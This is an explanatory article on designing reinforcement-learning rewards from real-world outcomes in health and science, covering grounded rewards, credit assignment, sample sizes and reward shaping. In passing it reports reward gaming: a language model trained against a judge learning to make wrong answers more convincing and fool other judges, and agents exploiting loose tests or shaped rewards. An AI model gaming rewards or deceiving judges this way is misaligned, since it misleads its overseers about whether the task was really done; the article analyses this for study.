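# Rewards from real-world outcomes: designing learning signals when feedback is rare and late, in science and health

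## What grounded rewards are and how they differ from human judgements

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system learns by trial and error which actions to take. After the system acts, it receives a number, called the reward, and a training procedure adjusts it to earn as much reward as possible in future. The reward can come from a person, usually an expert, who judges whether the action looks good. It can also come from waiting to measure what the action brought about, and researchers now call this kind of reward grounded. Choosing between the two is difficult in medicine and the natural sciences, because the measurements people care about, such as whether the patient lived or the drug worked, tend to be late, rare and affected by chance.

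### States, actions, rewards and returns

Suppose doctors treating a patient with a severe infection make ten treatment decisions, one every few hours, and after the tenth the patient either survives or dies. The patient's condition at each decision is the *state*, and the treatment the doctors give is the *action*. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Part of a policy might be to give a certain amount of fluid when blood pressure is below a certain level. In practice, nobody sees the whole state, only readings and test results, so a policy has to be based on the patient's history of readings and treatments.

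The simplest honest reward for this course of treatment is 0 after each of the first nine decisions, then 1 after the tenth if the patient survives and 0 if the patient dies. What the system learns to maximise is the *return*, the sum of the rewards from a given decision onwards, with later rewards usually counting for less. Counted from the first decision it is

G₁ = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γ⁹r₁₀

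where r₁ to r₁₀ are the rewards and γ (gamma), the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. Every term but the last is zero here, so a survivor's return is γ⁹, which is 1 if γ is 1, about 0.91 if γ is 0.99 and only 0.39 if γ is 0.9. With γ at 0 the first nine decisions would earn nothing whatever happened to the patient.

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives two reasons for discounting future rewards: it keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end, and it favours reaching the goal sooner. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. In a hospital, the discount therefore slightly penalises two extra steps of treatment, even if nobody intended that. Murphy notes that γ can be 1 when the length of the course is fixed and known, as with the ten decisions.

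The *value function* gives the average return expected from a given state under a given policy. With γ at 1 and a reward of 1 for survival, the value of a state is the patient's chance of surviving from there if the doctors follow the policy. The value of an action is the chance of survival if the doctors take that action now and follow the policy afterwards. Learning means trying actions, comparing the return with the value expected beforehand, and making actions that turn out better than expected more likely. If the expected chance of survival was 0.7 and the patient lives, the result is 0.3 better than expected, but it is unclear which of the ten decisions, if any, produced the difference. Working out which earlier actions caused a later outcome is the problem of *credit assignment*.

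Much of the recent progress of language models comes from training in which credit assignment is far easier. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, point out that the usual training on mathematics and code is a special case with only one step, in which the model receives one question, gives one answer and gets one reward. Credit assignment becomes a central problem once a system acts repeatedly and later outcomes depend on earlier decisions.

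### Judging before and measuring after

Silver and Sutton named this contrast in their April 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. In *human prejudgement*, an expert decides whether an action is good, or picks the best of several, before its consequences are known. Most language models that learn from human preferences learn this way. *Grounded rewards* are signals that arise from the environment itself. A health assistant might receive a reward that combines the user's resting heart rate, sleep duration and activity levels. A scientific system meant to reduce global warming might be rewarded on measured carbon dioxide levels, and one looking for a stronger material on tensile strength (how hard one can pull before the material breaks). The last example fits the definition a little loosely, because Silver and Sutton take the tensile strength from a materials simulator, which reflects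 real consequences only to the extent that it models the material correctly.

A reward is grounded if it measures the result of an action, whether the measurement comes from a person or an instrument. Silver and Sutton count a user's report of how bad a headache is, or how tired they feel after exercise, as grounded because it measures what the assistant's advice led to. An expert who approves the assistant's treatment plan in advance is making a prejudgement, however well qualified they are.

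This distinction differs from the one between human and automated feedback, which Wu (2025) uses in *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of reward methods for language models. The automated group includes both compilers, which report whether a program builds, and language models that critique their own answers. The before-and-after test separates these two, because a model that grades an untried treatment plan is judging it in advance, even though no human is involved. A person can also judge either before or after the outcome. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes foresight value, which a person bases on their own prediction of what will happen, from value judged in hindsight. Its theoretical analysis finds that letting raters see outcomes before they rate generally reduces the mismatch between what a system learns and what people want. The method uses simulated outcomes, so it falls somewhere between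 the two categories, but the improvement comes from having raters judge later while keeping them as the source of the reward.

Whether a reward is grounded depends on how it is scored, not on whether the system interacts with the world. Yang and colleagues describe language models that run programs while they reason but are rewarded for matching a stored answer. Running the programs gives the model new information but does not change how its answer is scored. Two ways of training models to repair software show the difference. One scores a proposed repair by its similarity to a human programmer's repair; the other runs the repaired program and checks whether it passes its tests. In medicine, the counterpart of the similarity score is a reward for making the same choice as the doctor. A system trained with that reward could order any number of blood tests and still learn only to imitate the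 doctor.

Whether a signal is grounded also depends on the goal. Silver and Sutton include "likes" among their grounded signals, alongside health metrics and exam results. A like is a measured consequence if the goal is to please users. But if the goal is to make them healthier, a like given as soon as the advice arrives is a prejudgement, because the user has not yet followed the advice.

Grounded rewards still depend on human judgement, because someone chooses the measurements and decides how much each one counts. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) classifies hand-designed rewards as human-provided for this reason. Its example is a simulated walking robot rewarded for staying upright, moving forward and saving effort, with weights chosen by an engineer. Deciding how much an hour of sleep counts relative to five beats per minute of resting heart rate is the same kind of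 choice, and no measurement settles it. Silver and Sutton propose letting users guide this choice through their feedback, though whether that is safe is a separate question.

### The two kinds of reward compared

The main argument for grounded rewards is that a system can learn things from them that human raters would mark as wrong. Suppose that giving less fluid at the third decision would raise survival from 70 to 75 per cent, but every expert on the panel believes it is dangerous. A system that learns from the panel's ratings will learn to avoid the better treatment, and more training will make it do so more reliably. A system that learns from survival could, with enough patients, find that treatment. Silver and Sutton say that reliance on prejudgement "usually leads to an impenetrable ceiling". This is sound if the ceiling is set by what raters can recognise as good, not by what they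 can do themselves. People can often recognise a good plan that they could not have devised, as a chess player may see the strength of a move only once it is on the board. A system trained on ratings can therefore outperform its raters for a while, but not in the fluid example, where the raters believe the better treatment is dangerous.

Against this stand several practical advantages of human judgement.

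| | Human prejudgement | Grounded reward |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Available as soon as a rater has looked at the action | As slow as the consequence: under a second for some program tests, years for survival after cancer |
| Cost | Expert time for each rating, less once a model has learned to copy the ratings | Close to nothing in a simulator, high where each outcome takes a patient or a laboratory run |
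| Noise | Raters disagree with one another and favour length and polish | Chance: some patients die under good treatment and others recover under bad |
| Coverage | Anything a person can form an opinion about | Only what somebody measures |
| Ceiling | What raters can recognise as good | What the measurement can detect, given enough outcomes |
| Typical failure | Actions that look good and are not | Reward gaming: the measured number rises and the goal behind it goes unmet |

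Costs vary more than the cost row shows. Wu describes human feedback as high in quality but expensive and hard to extend across fields. The standard remedy is to train a reward model on past ratings and use it to score everything afterwards. This lowers the cost of each prejudgement but doesn't raise the ceiling, because the reward model learns only from the raters' opinions.

The main weakness of grounded rewards is that they cover only outcomes that can be measured. A robot's controller can calculate the distance between two objects from their positions, but it needs other evidence to tell whether a surface is clean. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots, warns that conditions nobody measures stay unprotected. Office work has the same problem. *Echo* (2026), which studies AI agents in digital workspaces, observes that such an agent gathers plenty of experience but has no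 automatic signal of whether its changes achieved the task. For many tasks, human judgement is the only practical source of reward.

Both typical failures are well documented in language models. Yang and colleagues report that a model trained against a judge with no reference answer can learn to make wrong answers more convincing but no more accurate, and that these answers can also fool judges built on other models. Grounded rewards fail when incomplete tests or loose game rules let a system collect high reward for behaviour nobody wanted. The survey concludes that a reward's cost, its independence from the system it scores and its validity are separate properties that need separate checks. For example, a survival record and a resting heart rate are both about as independent of the treating system as evidence can be, but the heart rate is a much weaker guide to whether the patient is well.

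### Five defects of measured outcomes

People who object that real outcomes are "sparse" or "too slow" are often referring to several different problems. There are at least five, and they need different solutions.

A reward is *sparse* when it is zero or absent at almost every step. In the ten-decision course, nine of the ten rewards are zero, so the reward gives the system no guidance for most of the treatment.

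A reward is *delayed* when it arrives long after the actions that caused it. Delay can be measured by the number of decisions in between, which is nine for the first decision in the course, or by calendar time. A delay can be long by one measure and short by the other. Suppose a vaccination either does or does not prevent an illness two years later, with no further decisions in between. The reward is not sparse, because there is one reward for one decision, but nobody can learn from it for two years. A long game of chess between two computers has dozens of moves before the result but takes only seconds.

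Outcomes are also *noisy*. Two patients with identical charts can get identical treatment, and one dies while the other survives. Averaging over many patients reduces the noise, but telling a survival rate of 75 per cent from one of 70 per cent takes roughly 1,250 patients in each group at the error rates customary in clinical trials (a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference). That number covers only a single comparison between two fixed treatments.

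An outcome is *missing* when it happened and nobody recorded it. For example, a third of the patients might recover enough by the sixth decision to move to a smaller hospital, where no one reports back. If the database stores their missing rewards as zeros, the system would learn that treatments which get patients well enough to leave are fatal. Leaving those patients out is hardly better, because the remaining patients are sicker. Data from more patients would reduce noise but not this bias, so the answer would become more precise but still be wrong.

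The fifth defect is measurement through a *surrogate outcome*, an earlier or easier measurement that stands in for the one that matters. For the infected patient, blood pressure is a surrogate for survival. The health reward that Silver and Sutton sketch consists entirely of surrogates, so a drug that slows the heart improves one of its three parts whether or not the user is any healthier. Surrogates are tempting because they avoid other defects. Blood pressure readings after every decision are neither sparse nor late, and they are available for nearly every patient. Training on them will teach the system to produce good blood pressure, but it can't show whether that also helps patients survive.

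### Why patients and materials are harder than games and proofs

Go has only one serious problem from this list. Its reward is sparse, since each long game ends in a single win or loss. The calendar delay is trivial, the result is never lost, the rules involve no chance, and winning is the actual goal rather than a proxy. Most importantly, a computer can immediately play again, millions of times, so even a little information per game accumulates.

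Formal mathematics is nearly as clean, because a program can check each step of a proof. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, started from about a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians and, as Silver and Sutton recount, generated a hundred million more by interacting with such a checker. Small versions of the defects still occur. Yang and colleagues note that a checker can accept a proof of a formal statement that differs from what the mathematician meant, which is a surrogate problem. They also note that a check that runs out of time has not shown the proof to be wrong, which is a missing outcome. Passing a set of tests is likewise a surrogate for a program being correct, usually a close one.

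All five problems are severe in health. Each patient provides only one survival outcome, months or years later, after many decisions by many people. Patients differ in ways their medical records don't capture, some move away or stop wearing their devices, and researchers who can't wait for survival data use laboratory values instead. Researchers also can't repeat a patient's treatment with one decision changed to see how that decision affected survival.

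Science is more mixed. A laboratory can measure the strength of a metal sample fairly exactly in an afternoon by pulling it apart, but that strength is still a surrogate for how a part holds up after twenty years in a bridge. The carbon dioxide example is close to the worst case, because a system can learn very little from a grounded reward that its own actions barely affect. The concentration in the atmosphere depends on the whole world economy, forests and oceans, so the effect of any one system's actions would take years to become visible, if it ever did.

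Silver and Sutton concede that a new drug still needs real-world trials, which take time, and they think this may naturally limit how fast AI could improve itself. They also acknowledge that reinforcement learning's earlier successes came on closed problems with a single, precisely defined reward, and that those systems never extended to open-ended problems. AlphaProof and AlphaZero, a program that discovered new strategies in chess and Go, are their best evidence that measured consequences can take a system past human knowledge, but both worked where outcomes are easy to obtain, quick and almost never wrong.

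## Why rare and late outcomes are hard to learn from

A system that learns from measured outcomes can fail in two ways when those outcomes are rare and late. It may never find a good outcome to learn from, which is the problem of *exploration*. Or it may find good outcomes regularly but be unable to determine which of its decisions helped, which is the problem of *credit assignment*. A task can have either problem without the other, and the remedies differ.

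### Finding a reward at all

Suppose a system must make ten decisions with two options each, and only one sequence of choices earns a reward. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences, so a system that chooses at random succeeds once in 1,024 attempts on average. It needs about 3,070 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. Failures give no guidance, because a sequence with nine right choices earns nothing, the same as a sequence with none. With twenty decisions, there are more than a million possible sequences.

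A cleverer search does not help when the only feedback is a score for the finished sequence. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) proves a limit for almost the same set-up, in which an algorithm can draw random sequences of two-way choices and submit them for scoring. If roughly one sequence in C earns a reward, an algorithm that submits fewer than C/40 sequences has at most a one-in-four chance of seeing any success. With feedback after each of ten two-way choices, one attempt would reveal all the right answers, and the second would succeed.

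How far this applies depends on how often existing practice succeeds. If four in five of the infected patients survive under ordinary care, rewards are plentiful and the hard part is credit assignment. A chemist developing a ten-step synthesis that yields nothing unless every step works faces a problem much more like the random search.

### Dividing one outcome among ten decisions

Suppose that 80 per cent of the patients survive, and that giving less fluid at the third decision changes this by 2 percentage points. To detect the change, researchers could assign patients at random to two groups, or arms, which differ only in that decision. The number of patients they need in each arm is roughly

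n ≈ 15.7 × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the usual survival rate and d is the difference they want to detect. The constant 15.7 corresponds to a two-sided test at the customary error rates (5 per cent false alarms, 80 per cent detection). With p = 0.8 and d = 0.02 the answer is about 6,300 patients per arm, or 12,600 in all (a little less if survival rises, a little more if it falls). A hospital that treats 500 such patients a year would need 25 years. Because the difference enters as a square, an effect half as large takes four times as many patients.

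Suppose the same decision also affects a marker, such as whether blood pressure is back in the normal range by the next morning. If half the patients reach that range and the decision shifts the proportion by 10 percentage points, the formula gives about 390 patients per arm, a sixteenth of the number for survival, and each patient's result is known within a day. The marker can replace survival as the measured outcome only if it tracks survival.

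Researchers can test ten decisions in one trial by randomising each decision independently in the same patients. Each decision then splits the whole group in half, so the same 12,600 people serve for every comparison. Guarding against false alarms across ten comparisons raises the number needed from 6,300 to about 10,700 per arm. This design works well if the effects simply add up, but badly if, for example, less fluid helps only those patients who started a blood-pressure drug two decisions earlier. Detecting an interaction of that kind, even one as large as the original effect, takes about four times as many patients, and ten decisions contain 45 pairs that could interact.

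### The same noise inside a training algorithm

Reinforcement learning does not escape this arithmetic. Many training procedures estimate a *policy gradient*, the direction in which to adjust the policy's parameters so that the average return goes up. The simplest estimate from one course of treatment is

g = (G − b) × [∇ log π(a₁|s₁) + ∇ log π(a₂|s₂) + … + ∇ log π(a_T|s_T)]

Here G is the return, b is a baseline such as the average return so far, and T is the number of decisions. π(a₁|s₁) is the probability that the policy chooses action a₁ in state s₁, and the gradient ∇ of its logarithm points in the direction that makes this action more likely. The same number, G − b, multiplies every term, so the update makes all ten decisions more likely if the patient survives, including any that did harm, and less likely if the patient dies. Only averaging over many patients separates the good decisions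 from the bad ones.

Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) explain in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* that this estimate gets noisier as the course gets longer. When the return depends only weakly on any single action, the variance of the estimate is approximately the variance of the return times the variance of the sum in brackets. That sum has T roughly uncorrelated terms, so its variance grows almost in proportion to T. For an equally precise estimate, a course of 100 decisions therefore needs about ten times as many episodes (complete courses) as a course of ten.

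Suppose the policy in the fluid example makes each decision by a coin toss, with one adjustable parameter per decision. For the third decision, the 2-point effect on survival contributes an average signal of 0.005 to the gradient, while the noise from a single patient has a standard deviation of 0.2, forty times as much. To make the gradient estimate as reliable as the trial above, we would have to average over about 12,600 patients, the same number as in the trial's two arms together.

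Two common remedies reduce the variance by ignoring part of what happened. The first, discounting, helps when actions have short-lived effects, but Salimans and colleagues note that it biases the estimate when the effects last longer. The second replaces part of the actual return with an estimate of the value function, which introduces any errors in that estimate.

The paper's alternative, *evolution strategies*, changes the policy's parameters at random once per episode and then compares whole episodes. The noise from that single change does not depend on the number of decisions in the episode. On most of the Atari video games tested, the method matched a standard algorithm's final performance but used three to ten times as much data. A simulator can generate the extra data, but a hospital would need many more patients, and chance would still affect whether each one survived.

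### Complete returns and running estimates

There are two basic ways to estimate the value of an action, and delay damages them differently. *Monte Carlo* estimation waits for the end of each episode and averages the complete returns that followed the action. The average is correct in the long run but noisy. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, trace the noise with a formula that works backwards from the end:

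V(s,a) = Var[r] + γ² × ( E[V(s′,a′)] + Var[q(s′,a′)] )

V(s,a) is the variance of the return after action a in state s, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and q is the value of an action. The first term comes from chance in the immediate reward, the middle term from all the variance in later steps, and the last from chance in what happens next. A random event at the ninth decision therefore adds noise to the estimates for all the decisions that can lead up to it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the number of estimates affected by one such event grows exponentially with the number of steps back at first, and later only linearly. For an outcome that is either 0 or 1, the variance of a single return cannot exceed 0.25, however long the delay. In the hospital example, delay therefore spreads the noise over many more estimates without making any one return much noisier.

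*Temporal-difference* learning does not wait for the end. After each step it moves the estimate for the current action towards the reward just received plus the existing estimate for the next action:

q(s,a) ← q(s,a) + α × [ r + γq(s′,a′) − q(s,a) ]

where α, the learning rate, sets the size of the adjustment. Treating the next estimate as fixed keeps out the noise from later steps. But early in training that estimate is wrong, so the result is biased, and a late reward corrects the bias slowly. Suppose all estimates start at zero. The first survivor changes only the estimate for the tenth decision. The second can change the ninth, and the news moves back one decision per patient. In the analysis by Arjona-Medina and colleagues, the first correction to reach an action i steps before the last is α^(i+1) times the reward. With α at 0.1, the first decision initially receives a ten-billionth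 of the credit.

From this they conclude that the number of updates needed to remove the bias grows exponentially with the delay. The problem is sometimes less severe than the size of the first correction suggests, because later corrections accumulate. If every patient passed through the same ten states and survived, the estimate for the first decision would be halfway to its correct value after about 100 patients. Arjona-Medina and colleagues exclude this case from their claim, which concerns random sequences, where a new patient seldom follows a route along which information has already travelled back. Stored records also reduce the problem, because a programmer can run through them repeatedly, starting from the last decision, using more computing time instead of more patients. Errors in the estimates for later decisions still pass to those for earlier ones, though.

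*Eligibility traces* are a compromise that sends part of each correction back along the whole episode at once, multiplying it by γλ at each step. With γ at 1 and λ at 0.9, the first of ten decisions receives 39 per cent of the correction made at the last, and with λ at 0.5 it receives only 0.2 per cent. Setting λ to 1 restores the complete return, with all its noise. RUDDER avoids this trade-off by moving the late reward to earlier steps.

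### When one outcome is nearly as good as ten

These are weaknesses of particular algorithms. A more basic question is how much even the best algorithm could learn from a single final outcome, compared with a reward after every step. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, studied a learner that sees only the sum of the rewards in an episode. They recovered the hidden rewards by least squares, the method used to fit a line through points. Each patient supplies one equation with ten unknown contributions, and because patients received different decisions, enough equations determine the contributions.

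Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, extended this idea to much more general problems with stored data. Their procedure uses half the records to fit a model of the per-step rewards, fills in the missing rewards in the other half, and then applies any standard offline algorithm. Leaving out a logarithmic factor, the error this adds to the estimated value of a policy is at most proportional to

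H^(3/2) × √(C/n)

where H is the number of decisions, n is the number of episodes, and C measures how well the records cover the policy. For each step, state and action, C compares how often the new policy would arrive there with how often the records do, and it takes the largest ratio.

C compares the new policy with the records one decision at a time, and the same ratio for complete sequences can be much larger. Suppose past doctors chose between two fluid doses by coin toss at each of ten decisions, and the new policy always picks the lower dose. The new policy picks that dose twice as often as the doctors did at each decision, so C is 2, but it produces a sequence of ten low doses 1,024 times as often. Jia and colleagues proved that the amount of data needed to learn from outcomes alone depends on the first ratio, apart from factors that grow as a fixed power of H. Researchers had generally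 assumed that it must depend on the second, because only the complete sequence has a label.

A fitted model might overrate the third decision and underrate the seventh by the same amount, so that its totals match the records perfectly. Its predictions could then be wrong for a new policy that combines the decisions differently. The proof limits this error by using the *Markov property*, the assumption that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. Patients reach a given condition at the fifth decision by different routes, but their prospects from then on do not depend on the route. If the model overrated some routes and underrated others, the same later errors could not cancel both, and the totals would be visibly wrong. So in any state that appears often in the records, the accumulated error must be nearly the same for every route, and it stays limited when a new policy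 leads to that state.

This assumption is hard to meet in medicine. If a patient's prospects depend on the whole history of readings and treatments, the state has to contain that history. Each sequence of doses is then a separate state by the tenth decision, and C rises back to 1,024. Jia and colleagues make the same point about language models that generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, because the state there is all the text so far. If no doctor ever gave less fluid at the third decision, the records don't cover a policy that does, so C is infinite and more records of the same kind would not help. The guarantee also requires that the model can represent the true rewards and that those rewards add up to the outcome.

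Ren and Xie (2026) proved in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that with good data coverage but only one total reward per episode, the number of episodes must grow as H⁴/ε², where H is the number of decisions per episode and ε is the acceptable shortfall from the best policy. The best known lower limit for step-by-step rewards grows as H³/ε², so with ten decisions per patient, learning from the total alone could require up to about ten times as many patients. The worst case in their proof has only one state at each step, two actions and no randomness in what follows, so the extra episodes are needed purely because the rewards are combined into one number.

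Step-by-step feedback and feedback on only the final outcome need about the same number of labels, because step-by-step feedback needs fewer episodes but H labels for each one. This matters where people supply the labels. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives the example of a compliance assistant that reasons through 12 legal steps. An expert or another model would have to label all 12 steps, instead of only the final verdict. In a hospital, patients are the scarce unit, so final-outcome feedback is still at a disadvantage because it needs more of them.

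Unlike a system that learns from existing records, one that gathers its own data must also decide what to try. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) finds a similar increase in the data needed in that setting. Its algorithm needs about H times as many episodes as a comparable one with step-by-step rewards, provided that a single data distribution could cover all the policies under consideration. For each decision point, the algorithm runs an episode that follows the new policy up to that point and then switches to a fixed reference policy, which helps separate the effects of earlier and later decisions. It also has to learn rewards and values together. Chen and colleagues show that a system that first fits a reward model and then uses it to guide exploration can get stuck, never collecting the data that would correct the model.

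### When it is exponentially worse

The reassuring results apply only when the outcome is the sum of rewards from each step. Ren and Xie also proved that no method can learn efficiently in general when success requires every step to succeed, even if C is 2. By their bound, guaranteeing a policy whose chance of success is within 12.5 percentage points of the best takes more than 256 episodes for ten steps, 262,144 for twenty and about 268 million for thirty. The search problem arises again here, within a fixed set of records, because nearly every episode is a failure and the failures look alike.

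Some outcomes that require a chain of successes are still common enough to learn from. For example, a patient with a severe infection may have to survive ten separate dangers. If patients survive each one 97.8 per cent of the time, about 80 per cent survive all ten, and the records contain plenty of both outcomes to compare. The exponential difficulty arises when success under existing practice is very rare, as in the ten-step synthesis. A chemical test after each step of that synthesis would be far more useful than additional runs.

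Learning from a total reward can be hard even when the course is short. Chen and colleagues constructed a problem with only two decisions and fully known dynamics, in which the reward depends on d features of the situation. The number of episodes needed grows as d² when there is a reward after each decision, but exponentially in d when only the total is available. The total in their example is as hard to learn as a function that stays at zero until its input passes a threshold, so most trials give no information about where to look. This problem lacks the good coverage behind their positive result, and an algorithm has to rely on the shape of the reward function, which the total hides.

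The form of the outcome matters as well. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, divided each episode into m equal segments and gave the learner feedback at the end of each. When the feedback was the sum of the rewards in the segment, extra segments hardly helped. When it was a yes-or-no verdict, whose probability rose with that sum along an S-shaped curve, the *regret* (the total shortfall from the best policy during learning) contained the factor

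exp(H·r / 2m)

where r is the largest reward or penalty that one step can contribute. For ten steps and r = 1, this factor is about 148 with one verdict at the end, 12 with two verdicts and 2.7 with five. Du and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid a factor of nearly this size.

Rare outcomes are hard to learn from because a nearly certain result carries little information. At the flat ends of the S-shaped curve, the answer is almost always yes or almost always no, whatever the learner does. The sample-size formula leads to the same conclusion. Detecting a treatment that changes the odds of survival by a given small proportion takes about 16 times as many patients when 99 per cent survive as when 80 per cent do.

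Different assumptions about noise probably explain why Du and colleagues' finding on sums seems to contradict the extra factor of H that Ren and Xie proved. Du and colleagues assume that each step adds its own independent noise, so a total is only as noisy as its parts combined. Ren and Xie require only that the final label be right on average, which allows for an all-or-nothing result such as survival. Graded outcomes fall in between. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single yes or no with a score on several levels and proves that regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of episodes, assuming that the learner already knows how each action changes the state.

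*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) reports later simulations that support this pattern, using between 1 and 24 segments and repeating each simulation 20 times. Shorter segments again made yes-or-no verdicts more informative but made little difference to sums. Uneven segments did worse than equal ones, especially when one segment was very long, as when frequent checks in hospital are followed by a single report a year later. Adding checks during the year would help in these models because each verdict reflects its segment's real contribution to the goal, but a blood pressure reading may not reflect that contribution.

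## What changes to a reward are guaranteed to do

When the real reward is too rare or too late, a designer can add smaller rewards along the way, spread the final reward over earlier steps, count failures as successes at another task, or reward something that can be measured sooner. Each of these changes can speed up learning, but it can also change which policy comes out best. Mathematicians have worked out conditions under which most of these changes do no harm, but in medicine it is often doubtful that those conditions hold.

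### Rewards along the way

*Reward shaping* adds intermediate rewards to the original one. For the infected patients, an obvious source is a severity score, a single number computed from blood pressure, kidney function and other readings, which goes up as the patient gets sicker. Sepsis researchers have used such scores as rewards. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that added rewards of one particular form leave the best policy unchanged:

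F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state before an action and s′ is the state after it. Φ (phi) is the *potential*, a number the designer assigns to each state, usually higher for more promising states. After every step, the system receives F in addition to the original reward.

The proof rests on a cancellation. Over N decisions, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … + γᴺ⁻¹[γΦ(s_end) − Φ(s_N)] = γᴺΦ(s_end) − Φ(s₁)

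because every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The patient arrives in state s₁ before the system has done anything, so no treatment can affect Φ(s₁). If the potential of the final state is zero, the added rewards come to the same total for every course of treatment that starts from s₁.

Suppose the severity score runs from 0 (well) to 20 (close to death), the potential is −0.02 times the score, and γ is 1. A patient arrives with a score of 12, so the potential is −0.24. After the first decision the score rises to 15, which subtracts 0.06 from the reward. The score then falls to 11, which adds 0.08, and reaches 4 by the tenth decision, which adds another 0.14. When treatment ends, the potential goes from −0.08 to zero, which adds a final 0.08. The total is 0.24, or 1.24 with the reward for survival.

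Another patient also arrives at 12, worsens to 18 and dies. The worsening subtracts 0.12 and the last step adds 0.36, so the total is again 0.24. The last step adds the most for the sickest patient because it cancels the earlier penalties, so it doesn't reward worsening. The difference between the two patients is still exactly 1, the reward for survival.

The same cancellation works from any later state. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the proof, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, show that the value of every action in state s shifts by the same amount, −Φ(s), so the actions keep their order. This shift holds for any policy, so a nearly optimal policy under the shaped reward is also nearly optimal under the original one.

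Designers can easily forget to set the final potential to zero. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. If the ending worth 0 has a potential of 1,000 and the ending worth 100 has a potential of 10, the system chooses the worthless ending whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. In the hospital example, suppose the designer kept the severity-based potential for the final state. A treatment that lowered survival by 2 percentage points but left patients 2 points less severe on average would lose 0.02 for survival and gain 0.04 for severity, so the system would choose it. Grześ points out that any state where training cuts an episode short counts as a final state, even if the patient's illness continues.

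### Rewarding recovery without penalising decline

If a designer rewards improvement but leaves out the penalties, perhaps because a patient can worsen through no fault of the treatment, the system can earn more from repeated worsening and recovery than from steady recovery. Suppose it earns 0.02 for every point the score falls and loses nothing when the score rises. A steady recovery from 12 to 4 earns 0.16. Letting the patient worsen from 12 to 16 and then bringing the score back to 12 earns 0.08 every two decisions. Repeating this over ten decisions earns 0.40 and leaves the patient no better than at the start.

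If treatment can go on indefinitely and γ is 1, this reward has no limit. With γ at 0.99, it approaches about 4, four times the reward for saving the patient's life. Under the potential-based version, each rise from 12 to 16 would subtract 0.08 and each fall would add it back, so the cycle would give no net reward.

Klassen describes a similar result from an early experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm. They trained a simulated cyclist by rewarding it for riding towards a goal, but they did not punish it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

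Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of change, apart from rescaling all the rewards, can produce a worse policy in some task. A designer who knows more about the particular task may be able to rule out that risk. For instance, if patients never got worse, rewarding improvement alone would not create a cycle.

### What shaping leaves undone

The best policy can still be hard to find even when a change to the reward preserves it. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one that receives only the original rewards but starts with the potential as its estimate of each action's value. A potential based on severity therefore acts as an initial guess that sicker patients have worse prospects. Enough outcomes will correct a bad guess, but a hospital with a few hundred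 patients may have too few.

The ideal potential is the value function of the best policy. Klassen notes that with this potential all remaining state values are zero, which makes learning easy. Using it for the infected patients, though, would require knowing each patient's chance of survival under the best treatment, which is most of what the system is supposed to find out.

Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* that potentials that rise as an agent completes parts of a task give no signal if the agent rarely completes even one part. In the ten-step chemical synthesis, a reward for each finished step is useless to a system that never gets the first step to work. Li and colleagues instead learn value functions from labelled trajectories and combine them to estimate progress on new tasks. They tested this in a grid world and on a simulated robot, where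 labelled examples are much easier to get than in a new area of chemistry.

### Spreading the final reward over earlier steps

Shaping leaves the original reward at the end of the episode, while RUDDER, a method by Arjona-Medina and colleagues, redistributes it across the episode's decisions. It trains a neural network on completed episodes to predict the final return at every step from everything that has happened so far. Each decision then receives the change in that prediction as its reward.

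Suppose the network predicts a 78 per cent chance of survival after the first decision, 76 per cent after the second and 80 per cent after the third. The rewards are 0.78, −0.02 and 0.04. If the prediction after the tenth decision is 93 per cent, the ten rewards add up to 0.93. A final correction then brings the total to 1 if the patient lives (by adding 0.07) or to 0 if the patient dies (by subtracting 0.93).

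Because every episode keeps its original total, the best policy stays the same even if the predictions are poor. This guarantee requires that γ is 1, since with discounting, moving a reward to an earlier step would increase its value. How fast the system learns does depend on the predictions. Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that in the ideal case the average reward for each decision is

q(s_t, a_t) − q(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

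the difference between the value of the current action and the value of the previous one. No later reward is then predictable from the current decision, so the system can compare actions in a given state by averaging the reward that follows immediately. This turns a problem with ten decisions into ten problems with one decision each.

Later states can hide the contribution of earlier actions. If blood pressure at the tenth decision already reflects the fluid given at the third, a network can predict survival from the last reading alone and ignore the fluid. RUDDER reduces this problem by giving the network the changes between consecutive steps, so it has to retain information from earlier in the sequence. Arjona-Medina and colleagues use an LSTM, a network with built-in memory, because a network that makes a fresh prediction from each state produces many small errors, each of which becomes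 a false reward.

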